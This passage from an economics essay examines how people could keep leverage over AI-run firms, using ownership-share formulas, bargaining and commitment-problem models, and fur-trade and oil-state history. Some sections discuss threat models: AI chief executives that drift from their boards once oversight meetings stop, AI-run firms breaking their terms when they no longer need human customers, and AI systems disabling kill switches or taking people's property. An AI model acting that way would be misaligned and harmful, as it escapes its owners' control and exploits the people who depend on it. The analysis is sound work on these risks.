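Both measures have to follow goods through the supply chain. An AI-run power company might sell 90% of its electricity to AI-run data centers and only 10% to households. If the data centers sell all their computing to hospitals that people run, people are the final buyers of all the electricity. In a similar case in Citrini's scenario, a software company charges its business clients for each employee who uses its product. When the clients cut 15% of their staff, they also cancel 15% of their licenses, so the company's revenue falls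 with the number of human employees even though it sells only to firms.

Statistical offices already publish tables of what each industry buys from the others, and they could use the same method to trace sales between the two sectors. They would first need to know which firms are AI-run. Companies could declare this in their tax returns, but they would need a clear rule for cases such as the San Francisco shop, where how much the AI decides is debatable.

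People could supply a small share of firms' inputs and still have leverage, because all other production can depend on a tiny amount of essential work. Statisticians would also need to ask firms which human inputs they cannot replace, and how long they could keep producing without each one. A firm with a year's supply of spare parts, for example, could withstand a strike of up to a year by the only technicians who know how to make them.

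## Human ownership of AI-run firms as a substitute for trade

AI-run firms that could grow without human customers might still have human owners, such as a teachers' pension fund, who could tell the firms to pay out their profits. If ownership works this way, people could keep their influence over firms that don't otherwise need them.

Ownership protects customers from price increases only to the extent that they own shares in the firm. Suppose the diagnostic firm raises the price of a batch of readings from 60 to 100. A hospital that owns the whole firm gets the extra 40 back as profit. A hospital that owns a tenth of it gets back 4, and one without shares gets nothing, even if every shareholder is human. Rural electric cooperatives in the United States avoid this problem because their customers own them, but at most companies the shareholders and customers are different people.

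### Why a firm would stop paying its shareholders

In Critch's story of the production web, the companies' shareholders fare as badly as everyone else, and he says little about how they lose their claim on the profits. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their users or owners want), questioned this in the comments under the 2021 post. He argued that competition may force every company to automate, trade with other automated companies and invest efficiently, but a company that obeyed its shareholders would do the same, so competition doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. An obedient AI chief executive could keep building factories and still hand over the money when shareholders asked. If food ran short, it could work as hard at producing food as at building factories.

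Critch answered that companies whose only plan is to acquire more resources tend to outcompete companies that also try to benefit people. He also described how an obedient system could gradually stop following its owners' wishes closely. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects its decisions. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to stop checking in, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all the others kept their meetings, but the boards fail to agree to do so, and antitrust law may hinder an agreement.

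Christiano thought looking after people would take very few resources, even over cosmological time. Critch agreed about the long run but thought companies could gain a larger advantage early on by ignoring people. Christiano would call a system misaligned if it kept the board content while drifting from what the board wanted, so he would fix the system, while Critch would put more effort into helping companies and countries agree not to loosen control. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubted that the story could happen with obedient AI systems, because they would warn the major governments, which have regulated companies over much smaller threats than human extinction. Critch still gave at least a 10% chance that cultures would compete to give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out.

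### How spending reduces the human share

The human ownership share is the fraction of the AI-run sector's capital to which people hold enforceable title. Suppose people have no wages and live on their capital. It grows at r, the yearly return, minus c, the fraction of it that they consume each year. All capital together grows at g. The human ownership share therefore changes at the rate

*r − c − g*

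Suppose people own 600 of 1,000 units of capital, r and g are both 20%, and c is 3%. If returns compound continuously, after a year people own 711 of 1,221 units, so their share has fallen from 60% to 58.2%.

In Sharma's *Growth Without Us*, r equals g, as in von Neumann's model, so the two cancel and the share falls at rate c. If c is 3%, the share halves about every 23 years, however fast the economy grows. But how much people can buy depends heavily on growth.

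| Return on capital and growth | People's consumption after 23 years, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 times |
| 5% | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 5 times |
| 20% | About 50 times |

In the last row, people are far richer than before, but their share has halved and they have less bargaining power. With 60% of the capital, people could outvote all other owners together, or stop more than half of production by withdrawing what they own. After 69 years they would have 7.5%, too little to win a vote, and the other owners would have 12 times as much capital to bid against them for land or electricity. If that bidding raised the price of things people need, their consumption would grow more slowly than in the table.

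Growiec and colleagues describe a similar future, in which AI systems respect people's property rights but build up capital of their own. They expect the human share of the economy to shrink to almost nothing. Inequality among people might fall at the same time, so a government that tracked only the gap between rich and poor could miss the change.

### When returns and growth differ

Returns cannot exactly equal growth if people consume anything, because the money they spend on food and holidays doesn't become machines. In Restrepo's model, output eventually rises in step with computing power, so adding computers need not reduce the return on each one. Growth then falls short of the return only by what the owners consume. If people own a fraction s of all capital, and whoever controls the rest reinvests everything, then g = r − sc. Putting this into the formula gives a rate of change of

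*−c(1 − s)*

If people own all the capital, s is 1 and their share never falls. Their spending slows growth, but there is no other owner whose capital could grow faster than theirs. If they start with 99% and c is 3%, their share takes about 153 years to fall to 50%. The next halving takes 37 years, and later ones approach 23 years. Sharma's result is therefore a good approximation only once people own a small part of the capital.

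Reinvestment by a company with human shareholders doesn't reduce the human share either, since the new factories belong to the same people as the old ones. Only capital with no human owner can reduce that share, such as the assets of a company without members or of an AI system with its own property rights. A government that kept such owners from getting started would prevent the decline, at least in theory.

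People could also limit the decline by not raising their spending as their wealth grows. Suppose the people who own 600 of 1,000 units keep spending 18 units a year. With a 20% return, their share falls from 60% to 56% and stays there. With a 5% return, it settles at 37.5%. This supports Christiano's view that looking after people need not cost much. If owners lose out in a fast-growing economy, it will probably be because they lose control of their firms or earn lower returns than other owners, not because they pay themselves dividends.

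A gap in returns could reduce the human share of wealth more than spending would. If people earned five percentage points less than AI systems did and spent 3% of their wealth a year, a small human share would halve in less than nine years. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* summarizes an argument that such gaps would disappear because everyone would have access to about equally good AI advisers. Everyone would then earn the same return, and relative wealth would stop changing.

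Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcast host, expect in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that gaps will persist because some of the fastest-growing companies are private, and only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They attribute much of this rise to technology that outsiders find hard to value. AI could make such companies easier to value, which would help small investors. But in a comment under the essay, a researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* expects AI systems to know more than people about new kinds of capital, and the human share to fall to roughly zero. Nobody has data on this, because AI systems don't yet invest for themselves.

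*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) gives an example of how an AI breakthrough could harm households that cannot invest in private AI companies. In the example, the breakthrough raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Shares in public AI companies would reduce the loss but not eliminate it. The paper is weak evidence because the example assumes the household's loss instead of deriving it, and because AI agents wrote everything after the preface. In the preface, Chen lists errors that the agents made and one that he introduced.

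### Who would own the firms

Humans could own nearly all the capital while most people own almost none. Trammell and Patel start from economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich built up capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Extra hammers are worth little without enough workers to use them, and they make each worker's labor more valuable. Once robots can swing the hammers, extra capital stays useful and this check on inequality disappears.

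The formula for the human share then applies between families too. If two families earn the same return, but one spends 1% of its wealth each year and the other 3%, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's doubles every 35 years. A family that spends its fortune could probably never earn it back, because there would be no wages to save from.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They think the income figure could reach around 0.95 if nearly all income came from capital.

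About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The richest 1% owned 54% of household shares in 2023, the next 9% owned 39%, and the poorest half owned 1%. If AI raised all dividends a hundredfold, the poorest half would together receive as much in dividends as all households do now, but those without shares would still receive nothing.

Many of these people own a house instead. Real estate makes up about half of the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house an unusually poor way to profit from automation, because it doesn't help produce computers or energy and little of its price is for the land. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

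The outlook is worse in poor countries. For about 75 years, they have on average grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment for workers who had too little of it. If machines no longer need workers, countries' relative incomes will depend mostly on how much capital they already have. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, and much of the developing world's share of that goes to foreign owners.

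Trammell and Patel also expect foundations and family trusts to own more and more if they commit to spending slowly. US foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets a year, which would barely slow their growth if capital returned many times that. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, finds it odd that Trammell and Patel consider charitable trusts as growing owners but not AI systems. An AI system that reinvested everything would save a larger share of its income than any foundation.

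People who own nothing would live on transfers. Mowshowitz calls such support charity, even when a government pays it, because the recipients have no leverage. He adds that the economy would be so rich that a very small tax could support everyone well. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) think transfers might last even if recipients have no leverage. Nearly every developed country supports many people whose labor has little market value, including the elderly and disabled. Rich taxpayers keep paying partly because their taxes fund courts that would punish those who stopped.

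These examples are encouraging but differ from the AI case. Retired people vote in large numbers, and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves, whereas an AI system that controls a power company has no such expectation.

### What turns title into control

A share can entitle its owner to dividends without giving her any control. The shares Snap first sold to the public, in 2017, had no votes. People who invest through index funds usually leave the voting to the fund's managers. But shareholders who have votes can use them to gain some control. In 2021, the investment firm Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil and got three directors onto ExxonMobil's board by persuading much larger shareholders to vote for them.

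Those shareholders could understand the dispute, which was about Exxon's returns and its plans for a world that burned less oil. Owners of an AI-run power company might face thousands of decisions a day, too many for anyone to review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns about unchecked AI work, which could leave these owners in what it calls a hollow economy, rich on paper but without working infrastructure. A shareholder who looked only at dividends and share prices would see no reason to intervene.

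The owners could pay a second AI system to audit the first. This would help if the auditor were honest and made different mistakes, but a copy of the same model might miss the same problems. If the owners did find a problem, firing the AI manager would achieve little if every available replacement were a copy of it. Boards that had followed Critch's script and given up their meetings would be the least able to choose a replacement, because they would no longer know how their company worked.

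Control also depends on courts that would enforce an owner's rights against the firm. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law against a superintelligent AI to waving a written claim of ownership at the sea. Mowshowitz doubts that AI systems with property of their own would want to protect everyone's property rights, because they could agree to take what people own while respecting each other's property. Governments have treated wealthy minorities this way. When Edward I expelled the Jews from England in 1290, the Crown took their houses and the debts people owed them, while other people's property rights survived.

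Trammell and Ho suggest a form of control that wouldn't depend on a court. Each person would own some valuable equipment with a kill switch that lets the owner direct, shut down or destroy it. People could then withdraw their capital much as strikers withdraw their labor, which would restore a version of the leverage workers have now, as long as the AI systems running the equipment couldn't disable the switches. They acknowledge that the idea may sound cartoonish and that, done badly, it would put critical infrastructure at immense risk. They offer it mainly to show how far control could go.

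### Spreading ownership more widely

Growiec and colleagues compare ways to share the income from AI and conclude that only policies aimed at computers, robots and other physical capital would keep working after full automation. They expect software's share of income to fall to zero, so a tax on AI software would become less important. Trammell and Ho rank some of the same proposals by how much control they give people.

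| Proposal | Who holds the capital | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income from a capital tax | Private owners | Owners can move capital abroad and lobby for smaller payments |
| Permits to build robots and computers, with a dividend | Private owners | Countries must agree on a limit and enforce it |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | People have control only through their government |
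| Universal basic capital | Each person | People must be unable to sell their holdings |

Universal basic capital gives everyone a share of the income from companies. In one version, large firms would have to transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. The payments would grow automatically with the capital stock, whereas a government would have to keep raising a basic income to match. Growiec and colleagues say people must not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, or ownership would become concentrated again. But an owner who can't sell has one less way to put pressure on managers, so any voting rights attached to the shares matter more.

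Under the permit plan, governments would cap the production of robots and computers, auction the right to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens. Growiec and colleagues consider this equivalent to a capital tax with a basic income, but harder to evade because companies pay before they build.

Trammell and Patel prefer a progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. They accept that this would slow growth. They also mention limiting how fast people may spend their wealth, so that nobody uses up the assets their descendants will depend on. Such a limit would lower c, which would also slow the fall in the human share.

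A tax could stop people's share of capital from falling. If people own half of all capital and spend 3% of their holdings a year, a yearly tax of 1.5% on the other half, added to people's holdings, would keep both halves growing at the same rate. If people own a tenth, a 0.3% tax would keep their share at a tenth, and a higher tax would raise it. The tax has to be on capital because, as Growiec and colleagues note, taxes on human consumption may not be enough if AI systems use a large part of output for their own purposes.

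Every country would be tempted to set a lower tax than its neighbors. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If she puts all new investment in the other country, doubling her capital there takes about a decade at a 5% return, but at most a year at a 100% return. Trammell and Patel add that robot factories would not have to stay near skilled workers, and that the country that attracted the most capital might soon grow too powerful for the others to punish.

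Growiec and colleagues report one proposal for keeping companies from escaping in this way: basing their contributions to a universal capital fund on their sales in the country. A company that moved its factories abroad would still owe the same amount, but an AI-run firm that sold only to other AI-run firms abroad would owe nothing. The proposal therefore works only on companies that still want the country's customers.

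## What happens to bargains when one side's need is expected to end

A company that wants a country's customers today may have no use for them in ten years. If the AI system running the company expects this, it may start treating those customers differently now.

### Why a supplier keeps its terms

Suppose an AI-run power company has agreed to supply a hospital at a fair price and gains 10 a year from the deal. It could gain an extra 50 once by tripling the price during a heat wave, but the hospital would then build its own plant and never buy from the company again. The company therefore has to compare the extra 50 now with the 10 a year it would lose afterwards.

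If the relationship has a 0.9 chance of continuing each year, next year's gain of 10 is worth 9 today, the following year's is worth 8.1, and so on. The total is 90, so the company keeps its terms. If the chance is 0.8, the total is only 40, and the company breaks them. In general, a gain of g a year that continues with probability p is worth gp/(1 − p). In this example, the company is indifferent when p is five-sixths, or about 0.83.

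| Chance that the relationship continues each year | Value of later gains of 10 a year | Yearly gain needed to match 50 now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 190 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 50 |

The hospital could pay more to keep the company honest, but this soon gets expensive. At 0.5, it would have to give the company 50 a year instead of 10. The hospital could also make cheating less profitable. If a backup generator cut the company's gain from a sudden price rise to 8, the company would keep its terms even at 0.5.

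In the table, the chance is the same every year. If it is instead 0.95 this year and falls by 0.05 each year until it reaches zero in the twentieth, the later gains are worth 43 instead of 190. Breaking the terms today therefore pays better than keeping them to the end, although the company is almost certain to want the hospital's business next year. The company would do even better by keeping the terms for one more year and then breaking them, provided the hospital suspected nothing. If the hospital did suspect, it would look for another supplier early, and the company would have even less to lose by cheating.

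If both sides know which year will be the last, game theory predicts that they will never cooperate. Neither side has a reason to cooperate in the last year, so neither has a reason to in the year before, and so on back to the start. In laboratory games with a known number of rounds, however, people often cooperate until shortly before the end, though they tend to stop earlier as they gain experience. An AI system that had studied thousands of such games might stop earlier than most people.

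A company's reputation can also protect the hospital, because other customers may leave a company that cheats one of them. But that threat works only while the company wants some human-run buyers.

### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

The company could promise to keep supplying the hospital at a fair price after it no longer needs the hospital's money. Researchers who study war often examine why such promises are hard to trust. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that because war is destructive and risky, both states would nearly always prefer some settlement to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach a settlement is that they cannot bind themselves to keep it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that a rising state would like to promise not to exploit a declining one, and the declining state would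 like to accept. But both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may attack while it still can.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows when such bargains break down. Its reasoning applies to any two sides that divide a stream of benefits, cannot commit to future shares, and can each secure a share now at some loss. The paper's examples include coups, civil wars and governments that shield a policy from political opponents. People facing a growing AI-run sector might secure their share by shutting down data centers or seizing firms.

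Suppose the two sectors together produce 100 a year. If people tried to take control now, they would have a 70% chance of getting everything, but the struggle would permanently destroy a fifth of output. On average they would get 56 a year and the AI-run firms 24. A peaceful deal would save the other 20, so both sides could do better. But next year new robots will cut people's chance of winning to 20%. The firms could then expect 64 a year from a struggle and would accept no less, which would leave people with at most 36.

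Even if the firms handed over all 100 this year, it would not be enough to stop people from acting. If each year counts 10% less than the one before, 100 now and 36 a year afterwards is worth 424 to people, while acting now is worth 560. Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave people 60 a year forever, but by next year nothing would stop the firms from demanding 64 of the 100.

In Powell's notation, a bargain fails when

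*δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]*

M₁ is the value of what the rising party could secure by force, M₂ is the same for the declining party, B is the value of the whole stream, and δ is how much next year counts compared with this one. The left-hand side measures how fast power is shifting, which here is 0.9 × 640 − 240 = 336. The right-hand side is what the two parties save by not fighting, which here is 1,000 − 800 = 200.

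Suppose people's chance of winning falls by the same amount, but over five years. The left side is only 48 in the first year and stays far below 200 after that, so there is always a deal that people would prefer to a struggle. Yet by the end they could expect only 16 a year from a struggle, down from 56. A slow shift reduces people's leverage as much as a fast one, but there is no year in which they would clearly gain by resisting.

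People might also weaken themselves by making concessions. In another of Fearon's models, which Powell describes, two states bargain over land that provides military strength. If each small concession shifts power only slightly, the stronger state makes one demand after another, and the weaker state accepts each because it is barely better than war. Bargaining can break down when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts power abruptly. Approving one more data center is probably a small concession, but letting robots replace the last human technicians in chipmaking might shift power abruptly.

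These models assume that each side is a single actor that knows its chances of winning. But the human side would include billions of people, and nobody knows how likely a government would be to win control of an AI-run power grid. The human-run sector is therefore more likely to make a long series of concessions than to force a confrontation early on purpose.

### Bargaining early for terms that last

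If late promises are worth little, people should bargain while AI-run firms, or the companies that develop them, still need payments, workers and permits. OpenAI and Anthropic need these today, because they have committed to buying far more computing than their current revenue could pay for. They would probably give up more for a permit now than a self-sufficient firm would later. But it is difficult to get something from them that will keep its value once they no longer need people.

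A deposit might keep the power company to its terms. Suppose the company places 60 with an independent trustee, who will give it to the hospital if the company breaks those terms. Cheating would then gain the company 50 and lose it 60, so it would keep its terms even in the last year. This works only if the company can't take the deposit back and still values it. Dollars would be a poor choice if AI-run firms might switch to a currency of their own. Title to land or computers would probably keep its value to them for longer.

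People could also ask for assets instead of future payments. A firm can simply stop paying a promised dividend, but it would have to seize a power station that a city already owns and operates. Leasing land instead of selling it helps for the same reason, as do reserve generators and the kill switches that Trammell and Ho suggest. All of these let people keep some of their power to hurt the firm and depend less on its goodwill.

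A government could slow the shift in power by licensing robot factories in stages and approving each stage only if the owners had kept their earlier promises. That would give the owners a reason to keep their promises until they received the last license.

AI systems might be able to make a promise that states cannot. A company could train its system to follow certain terms and let outsiders inspect it. If the inspectors could confirm that the system would still follow those terms once it was dominant, Fearon's problem would largely disappear. But researchers can't yet check a model's goals that reliably. Even if they could, the company could retrain the system afterwards or lose its market to rivals that had made no promise.

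Early bargaining has risks too. If one country asks for too much, companies may build in another. People may also ask for the wrong thing. For example, a fixed payment that looks generous today would be trivial in an economy that had grown a hundredfold. A mistake in a permanent agreement would be hard to correct and could hurt people for generations.

### Furs and allies around the Great Lakes

Native peoples around the Great Lakes had leverage over Europeans for more than a century. Historian Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) traces how they lost it. In his account, the French wanted furs and allies against the British but had too few soldiers and settlers to control the region. The Native peoples wanted European goods and help against the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois). Neither side could force the other, so they developed shared customs for trading, giving gifts and settling killings.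 Rivalry between Europeans had strengthened Native peoples' position from early on. The French and the Dutch both supplied guns to their Indigenous allies in the seventeenth century, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Fur Trade*.

After Britain defeated the French, its commander, Jeffery Amherst, thought it no longer needed to buy Native peoples' friendship, so he cut back on gifts and gunpowder. In 1763, Native forces captured eight British forts, and the British resumed the gifts. Britain still needed Native allies, and it kept seeking them until the War of 1812 ended and it stopped competing with the United States for the region. American settlers wanted the land itself. By the end of the 1840s, the US government had removed most Native people from Ohio, Indiana and Illinois.

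*How to Read the New Histories of Empire, Part 2* objects that White is defending a subtler form of empire, in which the French remade Native institutions for their own benefit. If so, the French treated Native peoples better because they needed them, but the two sides were not equals.

Fur prices around Hudson Bay, farther north, show how much sellers gained from a rival buyer. *Agents of their Own Desires* (Carlos and Lewis, 2001) uses the accounts of York Factory, the largest trading post of the Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs for the English market. In 1730, Native traders brought furs that the company's official price list valued at 47,656 beaver skins, and received goods and gifts that the same list valued at 33,734. This gives a price index of 70.8, where 100 would mean trade at the official rates. The index stayed near 70 until French traders arrived in the mid-1730s, and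 reached 115 by the early 1750s, a rise of 62%. Carlos and Lewis caution that an index below 100 does not mean the company was cheating.

Fort Albany, another of the company's posts, had a similar history. Its index was close to 70 from 1713 to 1731, then jumped to 81 in 1732, when a French trader named La Vérendrye entered the area. York Factory's index jumped in 1738, the year he set up a post inland from there.

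Beaver hats were also becoming more popular in Europe, so French competition was not the only reason the price rose at Fort Albany. But the London prices that Carlos and Lewis report suggest that competition mattered a great deal. The average pelt sold there for about 5.3 shillings from 1713 to 1722 and about 7.4 from 1723 to 1731, yet the price at Fort Albany hardly moved until La Vérendrye appeared. Carlos and Lewis also found that fur prices were more stable at Churchill, a post without French competition.

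The company and the Native traders depended on each other. Only the traders hunted and trapped the furs, which gave them some leverage even without a rival buyer. Before the French arrived, they often rejected poor goods, and the company responded by improving quality. Once the French gave the traders another buyer, the company raised the price it paid, so they got more goods for their furs.

Higher prices also led to overhunting. York Factory took in an average of 34,300 beaver pelts a year from 1740 to 1743, but only 15,500 a year in the 1760s. In 1821, the Hudson's Bay Company merged with its main competitor and became the only buyer in much of the north until the late 1840s. It paid in credit, so sellers had to spend their earnings at the post where they sold their furs. According to eCampusOntario, it began paying cash only in the late nineteenth century, when the railroad was bringing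 rival traders closer. By then silk had replaced beaver in fashionable hats.

There are several reasons to be cautious about applying this history to AI-run suppliers. Disease, war and settlers' demand for land also weakened Native peoples, so the end of European need was only part of the cause. The price figures come from a period when both the French and the English still wanted furs, so they are evidence about competition between buyers, not the end of need. Native peoples around Hudson Bay could also live without the trade. Carlos and Lewis estimate that hunting, gathering, food preparation and some farming took up at least 75% to 80% of their labor. A hospital that buys all its electricity and scan readings from AI-run firms could not stop buying so easily.

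### Governments that live on oil

A government that owns oil fields depends much less on people earning and spending money than one that relies on taxes, so political scientists have asked whether it also listens to them less. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that countries that exported more oil tended to be less democratic. The link was stronger in poor countries, and it held outside the Middle East and when exports were fairly small. Other minerals had a similar effect. He found at least limited support for three explanations: rulers can use oil money to keep taxes low and buy support, they can use it to pay for security forces, and growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that tend to produce democracy.

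Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that also affect how they are governed, so Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800. They found that a country did not become more authoritarian as it came to rely more on resources. In many of their tests, it became more democratic.

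Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that the effect had changed. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income democratized at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it democratized more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments took over most of the industry. Until then, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit, so oil did not free rulers from needing taxpayers. This explanation fits the timing well, but the pattern does not hold everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning showing that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratize than those without it.

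Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to have a similar effect on governments and companies. They argue that powerful organizations care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the organizations' hold on power. Once AI systems do the work, a state can fund itself by taxing AI companies, and schools no longer pay for themselves. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. An oil state also needs soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace.

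A government with oil money can still look after its people. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, cites a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and each was under one ruler for decades from the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

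The oil research is weaker evidence about people who already live in democracies. Andersen and Ross, like Haber and Menaldo, study whether dictatorships become democratic, not whether democracies collapse when they find oil. Drago and Laine themselves cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norwegians also kept their jobs and went on paying taxes, and no democracy has yet had to survive without needing its citizens' work.

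A government that depended on taxes from AI-run firms would also be a poor ally for the firms' customers. If a hospital complained about the price of electricity, the government would have to weigh the interests of its voters against its own tax revenue, which a lower price could reduce.

### How quickly leverage went, and what outlasted it

The speed of these changes varied widely. Fur prices could jump in the same year a rival arrived. Around the Great Lakes, Native peoples lost most of their land in about a generation after 1815. The oil companies lost control of their fields within about a decade, although their contracts ran for much longer. Kuwait's 1934 agreement with its foreign operators was supposed to last 75 years, but the government took over completely after 41. Because the companies could not remove the wells they had already drilled, they were in a similar position to people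 who had sold their land to an AI-run firm.

Prices at York Factory gave little warning, since they were still rising in the 1740s, when the beaver population was already shrinking. A Native trader would have learned more by counting the companies that wanted his furs. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil brought in about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A government that gets most of its money from AI companies needs its citizens less, but Norway's example suggests that the share of revenue indicates risk rather than predicting what will happen.

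Some terms outlasted the need that produced them. Alaska's constitution has protected the principal of the state's oil fund since 1976, and the fund still exists. The constitution does not protect the yearly dividend, however. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, and the state's highest court upheld the veto. By contrast, in the treaty that ended the War of 1812, the United States promised to restore the rights that Britain's Native allies had held in 1811. Britain did not enforce the promise, and it had almost no effect.

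The Robinson treaties of 1850 lasted longer. The colonial government wanted minerals on the northern shores of Lakes Huron and Superior, and the Anishinaabe gave up most of their land there in return for reserves, hunting rights and a yearly payment that was meant to rise with the land's revenue. The payment reached $4 per person in 1875 and stayed there. In 2023, Canada and Ontario agreed to pay $10 billion to settle the Lake Huron communities' claim, and in 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that the government had broken its promise. The Anishinaabe could collect the debt after almost 150 years of neglect only because the governments that owed it still obeyed the courts.
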